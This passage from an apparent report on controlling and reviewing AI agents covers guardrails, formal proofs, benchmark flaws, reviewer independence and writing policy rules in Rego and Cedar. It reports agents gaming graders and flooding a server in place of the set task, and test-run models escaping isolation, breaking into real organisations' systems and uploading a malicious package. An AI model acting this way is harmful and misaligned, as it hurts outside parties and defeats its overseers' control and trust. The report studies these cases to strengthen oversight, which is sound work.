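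The simplest control is to put the policy in the model's prompt. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), this cut the violation rate in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports a larger drop for Claude Sonnet 5, from over 98% of threat episodes to between 13% and 15%. The starting figures are high because the tests were built to provoke violations of rules the model had not seen. Other models used as guards let through 10% to 17% of violations, and a guard trained for the purpose let through about 8%.

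Deterministic checks do better on the rules they contain. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a method for compiling written policies into checks on tool calls. In simulated customer service, these checks reduced the share of changes that broke the policy 26-fold for an airline and 4.5-fold for a retailer. Most of the blocked calls, 61% at the airline and 84% at the retailer, were changes the agent attempted without first getting the confirmation that the policy required. Control software can prevent this mistake by refusing to act without a recorded confirmation.

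*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that, on a similar benchmark, its guardrail cut the share of episodes in which a rule-breaking call took effect from 2.0% to 0.0%, while two other guardrails made no clear difference. But its developers counted violations by replaying the calls through their own guardrail's rules. The result therefore shows that the software applied those rules every time, but doesn't show whether those rules are right. The smaller reductions in *NOMOS* are in one way better evidence, because a separate, hand-written checker counted the violations.

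A low violation rate may also cover fewer rules than it appears to. *SOCpilot* (2026) describes tests of models that propose responses to security incidents. Violation rates differed between model providers, then fell towards zero once a deterministic verifier checked the proposals. Two approval rules accounted for every violation. The rules that required a step or fixed the order of steps were never triggered, so the experiment doesn't show how well the verifier enforces them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) suggests more generally that deterministic checks help when the software can determine from the system's state whether a rule is broken, the tool itself would permit the forbidden action, and the agent's tasks actually lead to the violation.

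The same work distinguishes loud errors from silent ones. A failed call is a loud error, which the agent has a chance to correct. A forbidden change that succeeds is silent because the transcript looks normal even though the records are now wrong. Blocking such changes can therefore increase the number of tasks the agent completes correctly.

More often, control reduces how many tasks the agent completes. When it gave the agent no feedback, *LEANGUARD* lowered success on retail tasks by 8.6 percentage points, but changed it by less than one point in the other two domains. Zhu and Wang's prototype completed none of 108 harmless tasks outright, and only 36 produced something a person could review, which makes its clean safety record much less impressive. A check at the point of action can stop a wrong call, but as *SudoBench* notes, it cannot supply a call the agent failed to make.

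Some software repairs a bad proposal instead of blocking it. In *BiasMix-Finance* (2026), models drafted investment portfolios for clients with different appetites for risk. Every draft for conservative clients broke at least one limit, and the software moved each to a nearby portfolio that complied. This method works for portfolio weights but would be unsafe for account numbers, because the nearest valid number probably belongs to someone else.

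### Formal proof

A formal proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every input of a stated kind, so an attacker gains nothing by searching among them. Until recently, proofs about ordinary software took too much expert labour for most organisations to consider. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

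Claude's no-crash proofs started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The condition each test checked was restated as a property of the compiled program. Claude then proved that the property holds for every input under 64 megabytes, and Rocq, a program for checking proofs, verified the proof. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs it found along the way.

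*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. Nobody therefore has to trust Claude. The checker is small enough for people to verify, which is what Anderson wanted from the reference monitor.

The guarantee for the 123 libraries covers only 239 entry points, and it holds only for a model of one type of processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and a single thread. The single-thread limit matters for control software because the proof does not address two requests competing for the same approval, one of the failures that He and Yu worried about.

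The proofs also concern crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. A policy engine can avoid all of these and still approve the wrong payment. The NaN error was a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. The paper notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

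Proofs can also cover security rules, if the rules are stated precisely. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) presents proofs of security properties, including secrecy and authentication, for the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. AI agents wrote the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. Readers don't need to check those lines, but they do need to trust about 26,000 others that specify the properties and model the processor. For an agent's control software, the equivalent property might be that no call reaches a target without an unused approval for exactly that call.

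*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. A reviewer who receives a proof should read the specification and the assumptions first. In an article for the Ethereum Foundation, Gunton did this for parts of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The developers had announced a formal verification of its core components. Gunton found that the verification established strong properties for certain parts, but also described known limits and recently discovered gaps. A proof also cannot show that a rule reflects the law, so reviewers need to check that when they check the policy profile.

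### When the test is at fault

A system can also pass because the test is bad. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing agents. In seven, an agent could succeed without the ability the task was supposed to measure, or could not succeed despite having it. The scoring in seven of the ten did not reliably indicate success.

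In one of their examples, an airline benchmark included impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and gave credit if the agent changed nothing. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of that benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A bank that takes its tests from a public benchmark should first check how well an agent that does nothing scores on them.

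Capable models can also exploit a flawed test. Hamin and Edelman (2025), in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's own records and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have access to, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. On one cybersecurity benchmark, several models knocked a server offline by flooding it instead of exploiting the particular flaw the task called for. Cheating produced at least 4.8% of logged results on that benchmark and at least 0.1% to 0.3% elsewhere. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

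A payment-repair test could have the same weakness if the scorer checks only whether the exception is marked as resolved. An agent could then pass by changing the status and leaving the account number wrong. The scorer should compare the whole repair file with the expected result, including the fields that should not have changed.

People also need to read what the agent did, and skimming a few runs is unlikely to be enough. If cheating occurs in 0.3% of runs, someone who reads 100 of them at random has about a 74% chance of seeing none. CAISI recommends using AI tools to search all the transcripts, and in its own review people confirmed each successful case the tool found.

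### Tests that reached real systems

Security tests can themselves cause harm, as two AI companies disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI reported on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April.

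In Anthropic's cases, Claude models reached the internet through a connection left open by a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner, not through a sophisticated escape. Their prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

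Anthropic's first account omitted a fourth incident, from January, because its search had missed a set of transcripts. The account also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Anthropic withdrew that reading in September, after concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had acted recklessly. In a recreation of the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the original incident, because the reasoning led them to treat nothing as real.

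A test environment therefore needs the same scrutiny as the deployment. Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the tests began, and watching the logs as they ran, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Telling an agent that it is offline does not disconnect it, so a bank or hospital should do both. It should also keep production credentials and real customer or patient records out of the test environment.

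Some tests need a live connection, so the agent cannot always be isolated. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A check for open connections would have found nothing wrong. Such a test needs its own enforcement point, outside the agent's control, to limit which systems the agent can reach.

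## Who counts as independent and what a review can certify

A bank can run all of these tests on its own agent. The results may be accurate, but an outsider has only the bank's word that the tests were hard enough and that nobody left out a bad run. An independent review should remove that doubt if the reviewers did not build the system and do not gain from a favourable result.

Many reviews that people call independent meet only one of these conditions. A consultancy that helped configure the policy engine and later assesses it is reviewing its own work. An outside firm that has never seen the agent avoids that problem, but it still gains from a favourable result if it hopes the bank will hire it again next year.

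### Five kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | Who pays | Access | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | The organisation | Usually the widest, including code and live systems | An executive, sometimes the one who wants the agent to go live |
| Internal audit | The organisation | Any record or system, under a charter from the board | The board, usually through its audit committee |
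| Paid outside firm | The organisation | Whatever the contract allows | The client |
| Accredited body | Usually the organisation | Whatever the standard obliges the organisation to show | The client, and the accreditation body that can withdraw its status |
| Supervisor | Supervised organisations through compulsory fees, or the state | Whatever the law lets it demand | The public authorities and courts that oversee it |

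The internal team usually knows the most about the system and can, for example, learn about a forgotten script by asking the person who wrote it. But if the team's manager also has to meet the launch date, its findings might not delay the launch. US bank guidance on models uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism from people with enough competence and standing to force a change.

Internal auditors can take a finding to the board, so a project manager can't easily suppress it. They may lack the skills to attack an enforcement point, although internal auditors found the most consequential failures in Guda and colleagues' deployment. An outside firm is more likely to have those skills, but the client writes the contract and can leave the payment-release system out of scope or keep the report private.

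An accredited body assesses an organisation against a published standard, so the standard determines what the certificate means. Hsu and colleagues note that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's management system, not the behaviour of any particular agent.

Supervisors can demand records that no bank would volunteer, and a bank cannot replace its supervisor with a more lenient one. But supervisors mostly examine organisations and seldom certify software. If an examination ends without criticism of an agent, the bank shouldn't treat that as approval.

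### The assurance ladder

Hsu and colleagues propose three assurance levels for a claim about a deployment. The claim has the same form at every level, but the evidence for it is stronger at higher levels.

- **Level 1, asserted.** The bank compiles the claim from its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent.
- **Level 2, validated.** The bank tests the agent in its own environment. It may then say that it found no critical control failure under the conditions it tested.
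- **Level 3, verified.** A qualified independent assessor runs the tests in the bank's environment and signs a separate report.

Suppose the bank's policy gives the payment-repair agent read-only access to the supplier directory, but the agent's account can also write to it. At Level 1, the bank would compare the policy with the account's documented permissions and record the conflict. At Level 2, it would test what the account can actually do. At Level 3, an outsider would run that test with the same tool and requirements. Level 3 therefore changes who does the testing but doesn't make the tests harder. If the test plan omits a route to the directory, the outsider may miss it too.

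A separate flag records whether an independent assessor has also run the agent in a shared reference environment, using hidden scenarios that change over time. A bank can use the results to compare its agent with other banks' agents. Hsu and colleagues leave the flag out of the ladder because a good score in the reference environment adds no assurance about how the agent behaves in the bank's own systems.

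A deployment can have a different level on each of the four axes that define the claim: how much the agent does on its own ($T$), where it operates ($O$), which actions it may take ($A$), and the controls that contain it ($C$). The headline level is the lowest of the four:

$$L_{\text{headline}} = \min\{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C\}$$

Suppose an outside assessor has verified the first three axes of the payment-repair agent, but the bank has only asserted that its controls work. The levels are (3, 3, 3, 1), so the headline level is the minimum, 1. An average of 2.5 would hide the fact that nobody has tested the controls. The minimum is the better summary here because the other three results depend partly on those controls. For example, a finding that the agent never moves money would be much less reassuring if nobody had checked what would stop it from trying.

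More testing on the first three axes cannot raise the headline level. The bank could reach Level 2 by testing the controls itself, but Level 3 would require an independent assessor to test them. The rule therefore gives the bank a reason to spend money where its evidence is weakest. It also discards information, since (3, 3, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same headline level. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep all four values visible.

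Even at Level 3, the assessor still needs the bank's own approval logs to judge how much the agent does on its own.

Banks that run thousands of agents cannot afford an outside assessment of each. Hsu and colleagues suggest verifying the shared platform once at Level 3, with a claim about the most any agent on it can do. Individual agents can then stay at Level 1 unless their risk justifies a higher level. This makes the cost manageable, but a defect in the platform would undermine the assurance for every agent built on it.

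### What the ladder leaves open

Level 3 depends on a "qualified independent assessor", and Hsu and colleagues do not yet define one. Their September 2026 working draft leaves several questions for a later phase of the project:

- what qualifies someone as an assessor
- which conflicts of interest disqualify them
- whether the assessor works on site or the evidence travels to them
- how long they keep the evidence
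- whether a registry should check a sample of the claims that organisations submit

The draft also acknowledges that institutions and vendors have reasons to seek a favourable classification, and it leaves it to pilots to test whether its countermeasures are enough. Until someone settles these questions, two banks could both claim Level 3 after hiring assessors with very different skills and incentives. People who run older security testing schemes have already had to answer some of these questions.

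### The Common Criteria

Hsu and colleagues cite the Common Criteria as a precedent for graded assurance. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and it dates from the 1990s. A vendor pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national certification body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate.

The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, the laboratory mainly checks that the product's functions work as described. At EAL4, it also examines the design and part of the source code, and looks for exploitable weaknesses. EAL7 requires a formally verified design, so it comes closest to what Anderson wanted for the reference monitor. A higher level means that evaluators examined the product more rigorously, not necessarily that the product has more security features or resists more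 kinds of attack.

The comparison with the agent ladder is therefore loose. A Common Criteria laboratory is independent of the vendor at every level, and its examination gets deeper at higher levels. The agent ladder does not require an independent assessor until Level 3, and no level specifies how deep the assessment must be. A buyer would want to know both whether the assessor was independent and how thoroughly it examined the agent.

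The other useful part of the Common Criteria is the protection profile, which sets out the threats, assumptions and security requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall or a smart card. The vendor then writes a security target, which states what it claims one product does. Like a protection profile, a policy profile can be written once by a sector and reused by many organisations, but it is enforced by software rather than read by people. The document that Hsu and colleagues propose for each deployment is closer to a security target.

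A certificate holds only under the assumptions in these documents. In 2002, Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 under a protection profile that assumed a non-hostile, well-managed community of users and called for protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. Windows 2000 could meet that standard and still be vulnerable to a determined attacker on the internet. A profile for payment-repair agents would be similarly misleading if it assumed that only trusted staff write the text in payment messages.

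### Who may test under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, covers the testers themselves in more detail. Firms that the authorities select must undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. The testers attack the firm's live production systems, imitating the adversaries most likely to target it.

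Article 27 allows a firm to use only testers who:

- are highly suitable and reputable
- have the technical and organisational capability, with specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming (imitating a real attacker)
- hold certification from an accreditation body in a member state, or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework
- provide independent assurance or an audit report on how they manage the risks of the test, including the protection of the firm's confidential information
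- carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence

Some firms may use their own staff as testers, but the authority must first approve this, verify that the firm has enough dedicated resources, and make sure it avoids conflicts of interest while designing and running the test. The threat intelligence must still come from an outside provider, and the firm must hire external testers for every third test. The largest banks, which EU law classifies as significant, may use only external testers.

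DORA thus lets an authority check and supplement the testers' independence. The firm still chooses and pays its external testers, but the authority validates the scope, so the firm can't simply exclude its weakest system. Afterwards, the authority attests that the test met the requirements, but this doesn't certify that the firm withstood the attack.

A bank could borrow these rules when it chooses a reviewer for an agent, but the tests are too infrequent to serve as approval for the agent, because agents change quickly. In Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, a claim about an agent expires after one month or after any material change, whichever comes first. The tests also cover an agent only if it supports a function within their scope.

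### When the client pays the auditor

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay their auditors, although it comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and sends the results to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

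Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They left about half under the existing system and randomly assigned the rest to a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to cover the work.
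- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system to check the accuracy of the ordinary audits. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where a reading looks compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

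Price competition was part of the problem. Plants under the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts.

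The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they reinforce one another. Better pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, for example, and repeat measurements alone would not stop an auditor from profiting from a reputation for leniency. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had its own effect.

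Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. One important difference from agent reviews is that the factories bore little of the harm from their pollution. A bank may lose its own money if its agent pays a fraudster, so it has more reason to want an honest review. That reason is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, such as a credit applicant who is given inaccurate reasons for a refusal.

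Another difference is that a pollution reading can be repeated, while two competent security teams may find different flaws in the same software. A disagreement between them therefore doesn't prove that one was careless or dishonest. But a second team can repeat much of a review, such as checking which permissions an account has or whether the gateway refuses a request after someone changes the amount.

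The regulator in Gujarat also acted on what it learned. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. More accurate reports on AI agents may change little if nobody who reads them can impose comparable penalties.

We can therefore infer little about security reviews from the effect sizes, but the mechanism probably carries over wherever an organisation can shop for a lenient reviewer. The trial is also a reason not to rely on certification and rotation, since Gujarat already had both. Regulators who want stronger reviews of high-risk agents could reasonably try assigning reviewers and repeating a sample of their checks. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

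### How access limits a review

Even a reviewer with nothing to gain can assess only what the client reveals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. The terms differed between reviews, so comparing them shows what each allowed.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic gave these METR researchers only its internal risk report. It had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the researchers did not change their conclusions.

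The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

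A little extra access therefore changed what the reviewers believed. A reviewer who sees only the client's report can mostly check only whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, and can't establish whether the evidence is complete. If a bank gave a reviewer only the design documents for its payment-repair agent, the reviewer could criticise the accounts described in them but couldn't discover an account the bank had forgotten.

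Earlier reviews involved wider access. For a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received an unredacted risk report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. "Reviewed by METR" could describe any of these arrangements, so reviewers need to state what they saw.

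METR had much more access when it studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

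*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. A reviewer who saw only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

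Wider access can leave reviewers relying on evidence they cannot publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check the reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers depend more on the reviewers' judgement. A bank would have a similar reason to keep a security review private, because publishing ways around its enforcement point would help attackers.

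On October 15, three weeks before METR published its assessment of the research speed-up, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access and that evaluators should have no equity in the company. In a Ukrainian news report, Syzov (2026) adds that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

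Critics doubt that this is enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. A ban on owning shares would not address these ties.

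In May 2026, METR nevertheless published the conclusion that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim about the risks from automated research (METR, 2026). This is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic, but it does not answer the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but banks have no power to remove those examiners.

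What reviewers can certify also depends on what they can test, however much they see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Reviewers of control software, however, can certify that on a given date, in a given configuration, the gateway refused every altered request they sent, and another team can repeat the check. They have no comparable test for certifying that the payment-repair agent is "safe".

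## How a policy profile is written

A gateway enforces only the rules in its policy profile, even if a reviewer certifies that it refused every altered request. Most of the work of writing these rules comes before any coding. The author takes a sentence written for people, settles the questions it leaves open, and decides where each fact the rule depends on will come from.

### From a sentence to a check

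Consider an agent that clears old customer files from a bank's archive. Suppose the bank's records policy contains this clause, which is invented, since real retention periods vary with the country and the type of record:

> Staff may delete a customer file seven years after the account closes, unless the file is under legal hold. Two records officers must approve each deletion.

A legal hold is an instruction to preserve records that may matter in a lawsuit or an investigation.

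The author first traces each requirement to its source. The seven years might come from a statute and the two approvals from a bank committee. The bank can drop the approvals next year but can't shorten the statutory period, so each requirement needs its own source, version and date. Dates matter because a file may fall under the law that applied when the account closed. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes tests that apply the law as of each case's date.

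Next, the author splits the clause into its parts, and each part raises questions.

| Part | In the clause | What the author has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Staff | Does an agent count as staff, and for whom does it act? |
| Action | Delete | Does this include overwriting a file, or changing its expiry date so that another system deletes it? |
| Object | A customer file | Do backups and emailed copies belong to the file? |
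| Conditions | Seven years, two approvals | Does an account close when the customer asks or when the balance reaches zero? May the person who started the task approve it? |
| Exception | Legal hold | Does a hold on a customer cover all of that customer's files? |

Two careful people can answer these questions differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, they produced no identical rules, and only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After they agreed on a common set of terms, between 26% and 53% matched. Agreeing on definitions before writing any rules therefore reduces disagreement but does not eliminate it.

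Two encodings can look different and still give the same answers, but some differences change the outcome. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* cites work in which competing readings of Italy's electoral law, applied to the same 2022 data, produced different sets of elected deputies.

The author then chooses a decision for each possible outcome of the conditions. If the file is too recent or under a hold, the decision is "deny", because the records officers cannot waive either condition. If an approval is missing, the decision is "review", because people can still supply it. A missing fact also leads to "review". The checker in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* works this way. Each of its rules can hold, fail or be indeterminate, and the software asks a person when the result is indeterminate. The same checker only asks the user for confirmation before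 an important email thread is deleted, such as one tied to a live legal matter. The user's confirmation would not be enough for a legal hold, since the person who wants the file deleted usually has no authority to lift the hold.

Every condition depends on a fact that the agent should not supply itself. The account system records when the account closed, the legal department keeps the register of holds, and an approval service records who approved what. The experiment behind that checker showed that a model needs the facts as well as the rules. For example, a model asked to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer lacked the information that one innocently named file was only for HR and managers. The checker had those facts and caught 267 of 304 violations. Of the 37 it missed, 24 were edge cases that its rules did not cover, so a profile's author needs complete rules as well as complete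 facts.

The last item is the duty to keep a record, and the record of a deletion has to be kept after the file is gone. It should identify the file and show the facts, their sources, the approvers and the result. It should not reproduce the file's contents, because the bank would then still hold the information it had deleted.

In readable pseudocode, the finished rule might look like this:

```
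RULE    delete-customer-file, version 1.0
SOURCE  Records Policy, clause 4.2

FACTS
  closed_on   from the account system
  on_hold     from the legal department's register
  approvers   from the approval service, for this exact file
  today       from the control software's clock

DECISION (use the first line that applies)
  on_hold is true                            -> DENY
  closed_on is known, and today is before
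    closed_on + 7 years                      -> DENY
  on_hold or closed_on is unknown            -> REVIEW: find the fact
  fewer than 2 different approvers on
    record, not counting the requester       -> REVIEW: get approvals
  none of the above                          -> ALLOW

RECORD
  file number, facts and their sources, approvers,
  rule version, decision, result of the deletion
```

Suppose the agent makes four requests on 1 December 2026, each with two valid approvals:

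| Account closed | Legal hold | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2018 | No | Allow |
| 14 June 2021 | No | Deny (too early until 14 June 2028) |
| 3 March 2018 | Yes | Deny |
| 3 March 2018 | Unknown, because the register did not answer | Review: find the fact |

Authors most easily go wrong when handling a query that gets no response. If the rule said only "deny if the file is on hold" and otherwise allowed the deletion, a register that failed to respond would have the same effect as one that returned "no". The reviewer's job is to find out whether there is a hold, and they should not be able to approve the deletion until they know. Waiting does the bank little harm, because it can still delete the file tomorrow but may be unable to restore it once deleted.

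A fuller set of tests would include an account that closed exactly seven years ago, one officer who approves twice, approvals for a different file, and a hold that arrives after the approvals. To pass the last test, the control software has to query the register again just before the deletion.

### Choosing a language

A policy engine cannot run pseudocode, so the author has to choose a language it can run. Two common choices for permissions are Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, and Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows Cedar rules that check the parameters of agents' tool calls. Other languages can express duties as well as permissions. Many developers instead give the model its rules in plain language.

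| Way of writing the rules | What it can enforce | What it leaves to other software or people |
|---|---|---|
| Rego | Any decision that software can compute from the facts, including "review" | Combining separate "allow" and "deny" results, and acting on them |
| Cedar | Allow or deny, with prohibitions overriding permissions | Distinguishing a final refusal from one that an approval would cure |
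| Languages for duties | Permissions, plus the status and priority of each duty | Carrying out the duty |
| Plain language given to the model | Nothing strictly, though it makes violations rarer | Every rule that must never fail |

In both Rego and Cedar, an author who forgets about missing facts can easily write a faulty rule. In Rego, any comparison with a missing value is undefined, and Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* notes that this includes "not equal". A rule that permits deletion if `input.on_hold != true` therefore doesn't permit it when the hold status is missing. A rule that permits deletion if `not input.on_hold` does, because `not` succeeds when the value is absent. Both conditions read as "not on hold", but only the `!=` version is safe when the status is missing.

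abi-core's *Policy Development*, a guide to writing Rego rules for agents, contains a realistic example of the problem. Its sample policy lets a finance agent execute trades, requires approval from 5,000 upwards, and refuses trades of 50,000 or more. If a request arrives without an amount, neither limit applies, and the policy allows the trade without approval. The guide's sample test uses an amount of 3,000, so it would not reveal the gap. A default of "deny", which Styra's *Rego Keyword* describes as protection against missing fields, wouldn't help either. The sample policy already has one, but its permission to trade never mentions the amount.

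Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and a matching prohibition overrides any permission. But according to Cedar's documentation, the engine skips any rule that produces an error. If a prohibition reads the hold status and the status is missing, the engine skips the prohibition, and a general permission can let the deletion through. Cedar's designers chose this because otherwise one faulty new rule could make an application refuse everything. Cedar's response lists the errors, so an enforcement point can and should refuse the request whenever that list is not empty.

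*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a validator that makes policy writers check whether an optional fact is present before they use it. This prevents errors caused by missing facts, but a policy that passes validation can still give the wrong answer. For example, "forbid deletion if a hold status is present and true" passes, but it does not forbid deletion when the hold status is unknown. The safe wording is "forbid deletion unless a hold status is present and false".

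Cedar's limits make its rules easier to analyse. Because the language has no general loops, software can translate two sets of rules into logic and search for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, this analysis showed that a rewritten rule meant to stop interns from creating lists also stopped them from seeing their own lists. Such queries took an average of 75 milliseconds to encode and solve.

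Neither language keeps track of duties. A Rego rule can return "notify the records office" as part of its answer, but Rego doesn't check whether anyone does so. Languages based on deontic logic, the logic of permissions and duties, can express that a deletion creates a duty to notify someone, that a named officer may waive the duty during a bulk clean-up, and that one rule takes precedence over another. An engine for such a language can keep the duty open and refuse further deletions until someone fulfils it, but it can't ensure that anyone reads the notification.

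Plain language can express almost any rule, including one about tone, but the model may not follow it. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, gave agents their full policies in the prompt. In 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the task set, the agents broke rules that simple code could have enforced. The 78% came from tasks in which users tried to manipulate the agent. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5, so current ones may do better. When Hong and colleagues enforced the same rules in code, which prevents those violations by design, agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One likely reason is that the code explained each refusal, so the agent could try something else.

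Some rules, such as a requirement that the customer has agreed to a change, depend on the conversation rather than on any value in the tool call. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second model that reads the dialogue and tells the agent how to fix a violation. This caught more violations than checks on individual values did, while blocking less often, but it still relies on a model's judgement. Where the rule allows it, the control software can ask the customer directly and store the answer, which Rego or Cedar can then check like any other value.

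### Combining layers of rules

A bank can avoid writing every rule from scratch for each agent by building policy profiles in layers. A profile can start with a general baseline that suits any agent, then add rules for the sector, the organisation and finally the specific deployment. The profile also needs a rule for combining these layers, or a team in a hurry could accidentally loosen a legal requirement.

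Let $P_i$ be the set of actions that layer $i$ permits, and $D_i$ the set of duties that it imposes. The combined profile is:

$$P = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap P_3 \cap P_4 \qquad\qquad D = D_1 \cup D_2 \cup D_3 \cup D_4$$

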